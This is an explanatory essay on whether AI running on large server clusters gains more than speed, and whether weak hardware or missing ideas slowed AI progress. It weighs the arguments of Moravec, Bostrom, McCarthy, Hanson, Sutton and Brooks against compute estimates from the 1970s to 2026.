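# Does AI on a large server cluster gain more than speed, and did hardware or ideas limit AI progress?

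## Processors, clusters and the two claims at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that require intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or recognising a face. People have long disputed how much AI depends on computing power, and the dispute involves two questions. The first is whether an AI that runs on thousands of connected processors gains anything besides speed over a program running on a single processor. The second is whether AI disappointed for decades because computers were too weak or because researchers lacked the right ideas. Answering one question does not settle the other, though people often argue as if it did.

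### One processor and many

A program is a list of instructions, and a processor is a chip, or part of a chip, that carries them out. Each instruction does very little, such as copying a number out of memory, adding two numbers, storing a result, or jumping to another point in the program if some number is zero. The processor of an early computer carried out instructions more or less one at a time. Printing a payroll and playing chess both consisted of these steps, so the number of steps per second limited what the computer could usefully do.

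The VAX-11/780, which the Digital Equipment Corporation released in 1978, is a convenient example. The Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer* lists its speed as 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second, and its price as $120,000 to $160,000. According to *DEC VAX 11/780*, a page from a collection of old computers, this machine defined the unit. Thelen, in *VAX-11/780 11/750*, gives an original memory limit of one megabyte, enough for the text of a novel or two, while Datapro's *DEC VAX-11/780* (1978) gives two megabytes. Datapro also lists support for up to 64 simultaneous users. With all 64 active, each had an average share of about 16,000 instructions per second.

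A server cluster, or server farm, reverses that arrangement by joining many computers through a fast network so that they can work on one job. The largest AI site by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site grew from about 110,000 AI chips in October 2025 to about 440,000 in June 2026. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company filings. Each chip contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, so the contrast between one processor and many is less clear than it was in 1978.

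The network distinguishes a cluster from a warehouse full of computers. According to NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, its current Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of its own memory and can read from it at 19.2 terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second. Over the network, the chip exchanges data with the other 71 chips in its rack at 3 terabytes per second, and with the rest of the building at 0.45. Data from outside the rack therefore arrives, at best, at about a fortieth of the rate of data from the chip's own memory.

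NVIDIA's technical account of the Rubin design nevertheless treats the whole data center, not the single server, as the unit of compute (the field's word for an amount of computation). This describes what NVIDIA wants to build, and operators may use a site quite differently. Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that one training job need not occupy a whole data center, since the owner can divide the center among many users and tasks. Colossus 2 itself serves three companies. An operator could spread one AI over an entire cluster, but the size of the site alone does not prove that anyone does.

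### How large the difference is

MIPS counts all kinds of instructions, including those that only move data. The usual unit for AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 times 0.2. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine, like miles and miles per hour.

Epoch AI states the capacity of a site in "H100-equivalents". Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single NVIDIA H100, an earlier AI chip. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent (10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros). By late November 2026 Epoch AI put the site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, with 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on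 average.

| Machine | Processors | Operations per second | Multiple of the 1 MIPS machine | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 (1978) | 1 | 10⁶ | 1 | Computer History Museum |
| One Rubin chip (2026) | 1 chip | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | NVIDIA |
| One rack of Rubin chips (2026) | 72 chips | 1.26 × 10¹⁸ | about 10¹² | NVIDIA |
| Colossus 2 (November 2026) | more than 440,000 chips | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 3 × 10¹⁵ | Epoch AI |

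Only the powers of ten in this table are reasonably reliable. A VAX instruction is not equivalent to an arithmetic operation on a Rubin chip, and the modern figures are peak rates that real programs do not reach. The modern figures are also for 8-bit numbers, while the VAX worked with 32-bit numbers. On 32-bit numbers, the same Rubin chip performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which makes it 130 million times as fast as the VAX instead of 17.5 billion. AI models work well with 8-bit numbers, so the larger ratio is more accurate for them. The size of the site is also an estimate. Epoch AI says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The last row will soon be out of date, because the record for a single site, by Epoch AI's count, has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

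The growth in the table comes from both better chips and more of them, and the June 2026 figures for Colossus 2 can be used to separate the two roughly. The site then had a capacity of 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second from about 440,000 chips, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which is equivalent to some five billion VAXes. Counted in powers of ten, better chips account for well over half of the gain and the number of chips for the rest. Comparing a modern cluster with a computer of the 1970s is therefore mostly a comparison of chips. Comparing the cluster with one of its own chips is a fairer way to learn what *connecting* many processors adds.

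Under NVIDIA's plan, a site with 40,000 Rubin chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-digit numbers. A month at that rate comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A VAX would need 13 trillion years to do the same work, about a thousand times the present age of the universe, even if it performed one such operation with every instruction.

### Serial and parallel steps, training and inference

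Extra processors speed up only work that can be divided among them. If one cook makes soup for a wedding, peeling and chopping the vegetables might take ten hours, and the soup must then simmer for two. Ten cooks finish the chopping in one hour, so the soup is ready after three hours instead of twelve. A hundred cooks finish the chopping in six minutes, but the soup still takes a little over two hours. Chopping is parallel work because many cooks can do it at the same time. Simmering is serial because it cannot start until the chopping is over, and extra cooks cannot shorten it. A pressure cooker would shorten it, just as a faster processor shortens serial computing work. Engineers call the ratio of the time on one processor to the time on many the speed-up. Here it is 4 with ten cooks and about 5.7 with a hundred, and it can never pass 6, however many cooks there are.

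Present AI programs contain both kinds of step. Most of them are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers from data. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the result, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Thousands of chips can share the arithmetic within one round, but each round has to wait for the one before. Inference means running the finished model, with its numbers fixed. A language model usually produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the earlier ones, so the pieces of a single answer have to be produced in order, but a cluster can write answers for thousands of users at once. AI developers use their chips for training, inference and research, as Epoch AI notes in its estimates of who uses them.

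Memory matters as well as speed. NVIDIA rates its racks on the projected job of training a model with 10 trillion internal numbers on 100 trillion pieces of text in one month. At one byte per number, the model alone would fill the memory of 35 Rubin chips.

### What "slow progress" refers to

The complaint that AI moved slowly is mainly about the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers had promised machines that would translate, understand speech and reason about everyday matters, and their sponsors lost patience. An American review in 1966 had already found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and public funding for it stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British authorities that the field had failed to reach its grand aims, and the government cut most of its funding. DARPA, the American military research agency, cut its support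 for AI at about the same time. A second collapse began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers vanished. Companies then gave up many of their "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules, because they cost too much to maintain and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. The historian Thomas Haigh has objected that the field never shrank in the 1970s, since membership of its main professional group in America rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. Progress was therefore slow compared with what researchers had promised, and a shortage of researchers is a poor explanation for it.

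Recent AI progress has been fast. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's main library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters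 had still expected a proof around 2035. Both computers and programs have changed greatly since the 1980s, so we cannot tell from the speed of recent progress alone which of them had been missing.

### The two claims

The claim about clusters is that an AI running on thousands of connected processors has a *qualitative* advantage over a program on a single-processor machine: it has abilities that the weaker machine lacks, as opposed to the same abilities sooner. ("Qualitative" has more than one sense, and the claim fares differently under each.)

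The claim about history, known as the hardware view, is that weak hardware was the main cause of AI's slow progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both argued for versions of it. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, defended the rival ideas view, which holds that the field lacked the right theories and programs and that faster machines would not have supplied them. Much of the disagreement is about which factor mattered more, since a person can hold either view and still grant that the other factor mattered.

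Suppose that clusters give only speed, so that one processor with enough memory and time would produce every result that a cluster produces. Hardware could still have limited AI progress through a lack of speed alone, because researchers need to try something, see it fail and try again. They cannot do that when an experiment takes thirty years, let alone 13 trillion.

Even if clusters do give an advantage in kind, the ideas view could still be right about the past. If a laboratory in 1975 had received a modern cluster and the software to operate it, but none of the AI methods developed since, its staff would have had translation programs built on hand-written rules and no widely known way to train a neural network with several layers. Their programs would have run faster and, quite possibly, made the same mistakes. Any advantage beyond speed would have gone unused until somebody thought of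 a program that could exploit it.

The two claims also require different evidence. Computing theory, measurements of real clusters and comparisons between small and large models are all relevant to what a cluster adds. The historical claim is about what would have happened with other machines or other ideas, and the closest we can come to testing it is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

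The two questions overlap in one respect, because some methods may do little on a weak computer and a great deal on a strong one. A researcher in 1975 could then have tried the right idea, seen it fail and reasonably dropped it. In that case, weak hardware would also have deprived the field of some ideas, and there would be no clear answer to whether hardware or ideas limited progress on those methods.

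## The case that hardware held AI back

Hans Moravec came to believe that hardware was holding AI back when he tried, in the early 1970s, to make a computer judge depth from pairs of camera images. His laboratory's PDP-10, a large shared machine that carried out about a million instructions per second, was far too slow to do this in real time. He reasoned that a computer too slow for one basic part of seeing must be much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that this went against the prevailing view in the field and against his own adviser, John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were powerful enough.

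### Moravec's premises

Moravec (1976) began *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* by pointing out that intelligence evolved more than once in animals. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a simple net of nerves. Yet he describes a film in which an octopus works out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Birds do well on difficult learning tests using regions of the forebrain that mammals do not have. If evolution reached intelligence by several separate routes through trial and error, then intelligence probably does not depend on one rare trick, and engineers should be able to reach it too.

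Moravec's next premise was that the number of neurons an animal has is a fair guide to how much processing its behaviour requires. By his count, animals anywhere near human intelligence have around a hundred billion neurons, vision that forms images takes about a billion, the quick but stereotyped behaviour of a bee takes a million, and a slug needs only a thousand. He trusted these numbers because biologists who had traced the wiring of small nervous systems had found efficient circuits, and because an animal has to feed even the neurons it does not need.

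According to this argument, the computers of 1976 were about a million times less powerful than a human brain, but electronics would close that gap within a decade. Once researchers had enough power, they would find the right programs by experiment, much as evolution had.

The animal evidence better supports the claim that intelligence needs a large nervous system than the claim that size is enough. Moravec put killer whale brains at seven times the size of ours and elephant brains at six times, and attributed the human lead to culture. Nick Bostrom, who defended a later version of the argument, accepted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that a large cortex is apparently not sufficient for human intelligence, and guessed that a few fairly simple changes account for the difference. Both men assumed that whatever a big brain needs besides size is easy to find.

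### Two measurements of the gap

Moravec's first estimate compares the human visual system with a PDP-10 on the same kind of work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points. The eye handles about ten pictures per second. The part of the brain that processes them is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges, so he supposed that each picture goes through a thousand such operations:

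1,000,000 points × 1,000 operations × 10 pictures per second = 10¹⁰ point-operations per second.

On the PDP-10, a carefully hand-written program took at least 10 seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture of a million points would have taken 160 seconds, a rate of about 6,250 point-operations per second. At that rate, matching the visual system's estimated 10¹⁰ point-operations per second would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec divided this by ten because a programmable computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, then rounded down to about 100,000 PDP-10s.

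Moravec's second estimate covers the whole brain and uses a measure from information theory. A stationary rock computes very little because its next state is predictable, so he measured computing power by how much unpredictable change a device can go through in a second. If a device can move to any of N equally likely states in time t, its power is log₂N / t, in bits per second. Every microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers (small, fast stores inside the processor) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That comes to 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many instructions produce the same result in any order, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 8.5 million.

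For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or does not fire each millisecond. That comes to 40 trillion bits per second, which he called about a million times the computer's maximum. The ratio is 1.5 million with the uncorrected figure for the PDP-10 and 4.7 million with the corrected one. A person who shared the machine with other users and wrote in a convenient programming language could get as little as 10,000 bits per second, four billion times less than the brain.

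The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Moravec noted that the PDP-10's components could in principle reach 10¹² bits per second if engineers rewired them for each new task. The brain would then be ahead by a factor of only 40. By this measure, most of the gap comes from making the machine reprogrammable, and little comes from weak components. Moravec later stopped counting switching events because a system's structure greatly affects how much useful computation they produce. Comparing biological vision with computer vision is sounder because both systems do roughly the same task, and he based his later estimates on that comparison.

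### How a shortage can mislead researchers

Moravec also claimed that the shortage of computing power distorted research as well as slowing programs down. He compared AI research to the early history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things can fly, but inventors with weak engines found it extremely difficult. With enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers later learned the finer points of aerodynamics from poor aeroplanes that at least got off the ground. Moravec thought that AI researchers were trying to design the perfect wing without an engine. He believed that they already knew how to solve most of their problems by brute force, that is, by trying a great many possibilities, but their machines were too slow. They therefore spent years looking for shortcuts, even where they had no evidence that one existed.

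The choice of programming language shows this on a small scale. By his estimate, a program in interpreted Lisp, the usual language of AI, needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as one in hand-written machine code, but was much easier to write. A researcher with a slow machine had to spend time making programs more efficient, and so could try fewer ideas. With a faster machine, the same person could test several clumsy schemes and improve the best of them.

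Moravec gave several reasons why so few people complained about the shortage of computing power. The pioneers had suspected that their machines were too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better electronics would soon make up the difference. Later researchers stopped mentioning the problem, partly because they could do nothing about it and partly because admitting it might have cost them their funding. He also blamed snobbery among leading figures, who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where one finds the laws first and the machines follow easily, and he remarked that rocket engineers had not waited for universal laws of rocket construction.

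The history of flight supports this argument less than Moravec supposed. In December 1903 Samuel Langley's piloted aircraft, with an engine of about 50 horsepower, fell into the Potomac River at launch. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, after testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel and working out how to steer. Both inventors needed an engine light enough for its power, and none of Langley's steam engines could carry a pilot, but once they had suitable engines, better design mattered more than extra power.

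### The long stall

In his 1976 essay, Moravec wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, but that the results were "embarrassingly sparse". A critic could fairly reply that AI had made little progress despite much better hardware.

Moravec gave an answer in a chapter of his 1998 book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. He describes a "long stall" between 1960 and 1990, when the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Computing power was getting cheaper, but the money spent on each machine fell just as fast. In the mid-1960s, American defence money gave AI researchers access to $10 million machines. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The VAX-11/780, at 1 MIPS and somewhat over $100,000, fits this pattern well. Progress in electronics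 had given more people a computer without giving each program more power. The stall ended when machines could hardly get cheaper. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997.

The companion paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), reports that vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a patch of varied grey at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. Good programs for reading print relied on hand-coded detectors for parts of letters at around 10 MIPS, while some beyond 100 MIPS learned unusual typefaces from examples. Learning needed more computation than hand-coding, so more power changed which methods were practical.

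Bostrom used the stall in computing power to explain two separate failures. The first was that AI did not reach human level in the 1970s and 1980s. Bostrom thought this was impossible at the time, because it needed at least 10¹⁴ operations per second and researchers had about 10⁶. The second was that AI made little visible progress towards that goal, and for this he quoted Moravec's account of how shrinking budgets had kept computing power at 1 MIPS. The hundred-millionfold shortfall would explain the first failure but not the second, since researchers might still have made steady progress towards human-level AI.

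Bostrom added that the computers of the 1970s had about the power of insects and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". That comparison is reasonable for robots that followed lines on a floor, but it fits poorly with MACSYMA, a program for symbolic mathematics that Moravec had mentioned in 1976, because insects can't do algebra. The programs of the time were far better than insects at some things and worse at others, so a single number for brainpower cannot account for what they could do.

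### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depends on the median researcher's machine, he argued, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the largest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec needed to show that the power of the largest machines had also stagnated, but his chart covered only typical ones.

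Moravec replied to Hanson that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer. The few that existed went mostly to nuclear weapons laboratories and code-breakers, and attempts to build cheap special-purpose machines for AI had mostly disappointed. He also considered a mistaken idea to be a minor cause of the weak hardware, since McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need more computing power.

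He went on to work out Hanson's proposal in a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer with its support. In year 1 that computer runs at 100 MIPS. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times as much, and the power that a given sum buys doubles every year. Twenty doublings make a factor of about a million, so a field of 1,000 researchers succeeds in year 20. Dismissing some of them and giving their computer budgets to the others brings the date forward:

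| Researchers | Computer power for each, against the baseline | Year in which AI reaches human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Concentrating computing power a hundredfold saves only six years, because computing power that doubles every year grows a hundredfold in between six and seven years. Also spending the saved salaries on computers would gain the last group about one more year. Moravec did not believe that ten people could make in 14 years all the discoveries that 1,000 people make in 20, because he thought that many discoveries come from luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

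That was a large concession, because the dates in the table hold only if the programs are ready when the computers are, and the model has no way to calculate how long the programs will take. Hanson pointed out that if adding researchers never becomes less efficient, the best plan is to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware becomes cheap enough. Anyone who finds this absurd must think that ideas take time to find, however many people are looking. Hanson wanted a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on both machines and people, but neither man had one.

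His other objection was to Moravec's choice of evidence. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had all improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected processor speed to limit them. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had. They attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge that people still had to write down, a task that faster machines would not obviously help with.

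Moravec answered that the pioneers had made a giant mistake by trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. Most human skill is unconscious, he said, and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of those terabytes. Moravec gave no direct answer. He maintained that computer power was the "pacing factor" under current circumstances, but added that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering, which he hoped a robot industry would pay for. Hanson had the stronger argument in 1998, since Moravec had no explanation of where the knowledge would come from.

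### What happened to the forecasts

If hardware sets the pace of AI, predicted dates for human-level AI depend on how much computing a brain does, and estimates of that differ widely. For the 1998 paper, Moravec started from robot vision programs, which need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A retina makes a million such detections ten times per second, which would take 1,000 MIPS. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper, objected that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised. His own rough count of signals between groups of cortical neurons gave 10¹⁶. For an upper limit, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which he put at 10¹⁷.

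| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching in neurons and in computer circuits | 10¹² |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of cortical neurons | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 (upper limit) | Signals at every connection | 10¹⁷ |

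In 1976 Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the power of a human brain by about 1986. He repeated the ten-year estimate in a 1978 version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. The estimate was badly wrong. His own later price list shows that a 1 MIPS workstation cost about $10,000 in the late 1980s, so a million dollars bought a hundred of them, not the million needed to match a brain. By the end of the 1970s he estimated 20 years, if somebody made an effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he moved the date to 2020 or 2030, for a computer costing $10,000.

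Moravec's 1998 forecast, that cheap machines would have the power of a brain in the 2020s, was much more accurate. One Rubin chip performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, slightly above his estimate for the brain, although a data-center chip costs far more than the $1,000 he had in mind. AI that can help a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis also arrived in the 2020s. He deserves credit, since few people in 1998 would have named the right decade.

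But present AI did not come from a single machine of that size. A person of thirty has lived for about a billion seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁴ operations per second would have performed about 10²³ operations. A site with 40,000 Rubin chips performs about 4 × 10²⁶ in a month, some four thousand times as many. Moravec had estimated the power needed to *run* a mind. He did foresee that large factory computers would train programs for smaller robots, but he thought those computers would be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own. The brain estimates alone don't show how much computation training requires.

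Bostrom tracked his forecast in postscripts to the paper. He had expected the fastest supercomputers to pass 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he still saw no major breakthrough. He also explained that he had set out only the case *for* superhuman AI by 2033, and personally put its probability below 50%.

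Defenders of the hardware view can fairly explain the lag by pointing out that AI researchers did not have Blue Gene/L. Moravec predicted in 1998 that nobody would devote a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to making one artificial human, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for such power to reach AI laboratories. According to Moravec, the robot company Seegrid was guiding its vehicles in 2004 with about a billion operations per second, a hundred-thousandth of his estimate for a brain.

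Yet hardware was not the only thing missing. IBM could not have produced human-level AI in 2005 just by deciding to, because nobody knew what program to run. Bostrom's and Moravec's writings from 1998 show how far off that knowledge was. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, a procedure for calculating how to adjust each number in a neural network, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Moravec, replying to Sandberg, said that more specialised designs seemed much superior to neural networks for robots. Today's leading models are very large neural networks trained with backpropagation.

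The lag therefore refutes the strong form of the argument, that AI follows once hardware is adequate. It does not refute the weaker form, that no program could have made up for a hundred-millionfold shortfall in hardware, if the shortfall was really that large. The lag also suggests that there was a hardware overhang by 2005, meaning that existing computers could have done far more than anyone knew how to make them do. A defender can still say that Bostrom and Moravec misjudged neural networks because nobody had been able to try very large ones, which is Moravec's point about distorted research again.

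### The bitter lesson

The best-known later version of this view, Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), focuses on methods rather than machines. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error), describes a repeating pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and eventually a simpler method overtakes theirs through search (trying many possibilities) or learning.

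He takes his cases from chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, and the statistical entrants won. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using the game's special features. Those efforts proved useless or worse once others applied search on a large scale and let programs learn by playing against themselves.

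Moravec thought that poor machines forced researchers to look for shortcuts, whereas Sutton thinks that researchers chose badly because they planned as if computing power would stay the same. A researcher with three years and a fixed machine was often right to build in knowledge, since it does help in the short term. But the methods that won were those whose benefit grew with the computing power available. Somebody also had to invent those methods. Sutton writes that the winning approach came when cheap computation arrived and people found a way to use it well, so his essay is more compatible with the view that ideas limited progress than many of its admirers notice.

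Sutton's examples have the same weakness that Hanson found in Moravec's. They come from almost the same fields, where researchers already expected speed to matter, and Sutton does not count the methods that used a lot of computation and failed. Language has since provided a harder test, because understanding it seemed to depend on knowledge. Large language models acquired much of that knowledge by training on text, so computation did help to gather Hanson's terabytes, once people had made the text available. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton said that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him.

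The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the supposedly general methods are full of human design. Image-labeling networks succeed because people built in the principle that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and learning this from scratch would take enormously more computation. People also choose each network's structure and label its training examples. In his view, this only moves the human work elsewhere. He added that such methods need millions of examples where a child needs a handful, that only very large companies could afford them, and that chips were improving more slowly while using more power.

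Brooks is right about the human contribution, and Sutton had partly conceded the point by noting that modern vision networks still use "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". They disagree about how much weight to give a small amount of well-chosen structure relative to a large amount of computation. Brooks was also right about the expense, as the 1,246 megawatts of Colossus 2 show. But his conclusion that larger machines were not a sustainable way to make further progress has not held up so far, since companies paid for them and the models continued to improve.

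Sutton does not think those models clearly support his lesson. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He called the lesson an observation about one period of 70 years, which need not apply to the next 70. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that in July 2026 Sutton founded a company called Oak Lab and described current deep-learning methods, which underlie today's large neural networks, as "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

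Some of Sutton's criticism already looks too strong. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Five months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Sutton had told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because a program there can have a definite goal and work out consequences without learning about the physical world, so the proof does not settle whether generative AI can make other kinds of discoveries.

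Oak Lab wants to build a program that keeps learning on about 20 watts. That is the power a human brain uses, and the computing hardware at Colossus 2 draws about 60 million times as much. Sutton does not expect better programs alone to achieve this. He told 金 (2026), in the interview *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that much of the waste comes from present computers, which constantly move data between memory and processor. He proposed highly parallel machines that leave the data in place.

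## The case that missing ideas held AI back

Moravec's essay asked for computers a million times as powerful. John McCarthy answered with a page of comments dated 29 May 1976, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He replied that even a billion times the power might not be enough, because nobody could guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would lead to human-level intelligence or vision. He also thought that the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

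These statements are consistent, because a finished program may need much less computing than the search for it. McCarthy thought the finished program might run on a PDP-10, but a far bigger machine might help people find it sooner. He and Moravec mainly disagreed about whether the program would be found by experiment once the machines existed. McCarthy expected to need theoretical breakthroughs first, and Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that AI required two Newtons and three Einsteins.

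McCarthy still held this view three decades later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for the general public, he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

### What McCarthy thought was missing

McCarthy thought programs had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to write down. His example was MYCIN, a 1974 expert system that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students and practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. MYCIN represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, hospitals or death. A faster computer would have produced the same diagnoses sooner without adding the missing concepts.

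Among other things, MYCIN lacked common sense, which McCarthy wanted to express in logic. A person who hears about a bird assumes it can fly, and drops the assumption on learning that the bird is a penguin. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so researchers had to develop logics in which it can. McCarthy thought this work had progressed considerably since the 1970s but still needed new ideas.

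McCarthy also held, as a general rule, that if people do a task better than computers, or if computers need a great deal of computation to match people, then programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. By 2007 chess programs played at grandmaster level, but he thought they used huge amounts of computation to make up for their programmers' poor understanding. He expected that with better understanding, programmers could write equally good programs that needed far less computation.

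This rule makes it hard to test the view that missing ideas held AI back, because programs that fail and programs that succeed through heavy computation both count as evidence that their designers lacked understanding. The rule also assumes that every task people do well can be done with little computation. The only evidence for that is people, but the human brain may be an extremely powerful computer.

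Go is a better test, because McCarthy said which idea was missing. People divide a Go position into parts, analyse each part, and work out how the parts affect one another. Programs at the time analysed the whole board and played very badly, which he called a "scandalous weakness". Programs have since beaten the best human players, but their designers did not first have to work out how people divide the board. They combined search with learning from self-play, as Sutton's essay describes. McCarthy was therefore wrong if he meant that designers must understand a skill before they can give it to a program. But the designers did need new ideas about learning, and their success does not rule out a program of the kind he wanted that needs less computation.

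McCarthy's remarks on reading have held up better. Since the 1940s, people had been proposing a "child machine" that would learn by reading and from experience. McCarthy expected somebody to make it work eventually, but said that the programs of 2007 did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Large language models now learn mostly from text. Their success shows that people do not have to write down all of a program's knowledge, but McCarthy had not said that they would have to.

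McCarthy also rejected the claim that clusters offer AI more than speed. He wrote that machines with many processors are much faster than single processors can be, but that "parallelism itself presents no advantages". This is consistent with a mathematical proof that one processor can imitate many, given enough time and memory. He added that parallel machines are awkward to program, so people should use them only when they need extreme speed. Today's leading AI companies need that speed because no single processor could train their models in a useful time.

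### Running the method slowly

Moravec wrote that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false". In his strongest argument, he challenged the claim on the grounds that a researcher with a slow but working method can start it, wait, and show everyone the answer.

McCarthy took his figures from Moravec's own estimate for vision, which was that a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to run one picture through all thousand operations. The KL-10, a newer processor five times as fast, would need 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time.

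The true figure should have been even lower. Moravec had allowed a factor of about 16 for work that a program could skip, and McCarthy thought the saving should be larger. Even a factor of 16 cuts the KL-10's time to about 33 minutes. A researcher who knew which thousand operations to run could have had the computer understand one photograph in that time, but nobody knew which ones they were.

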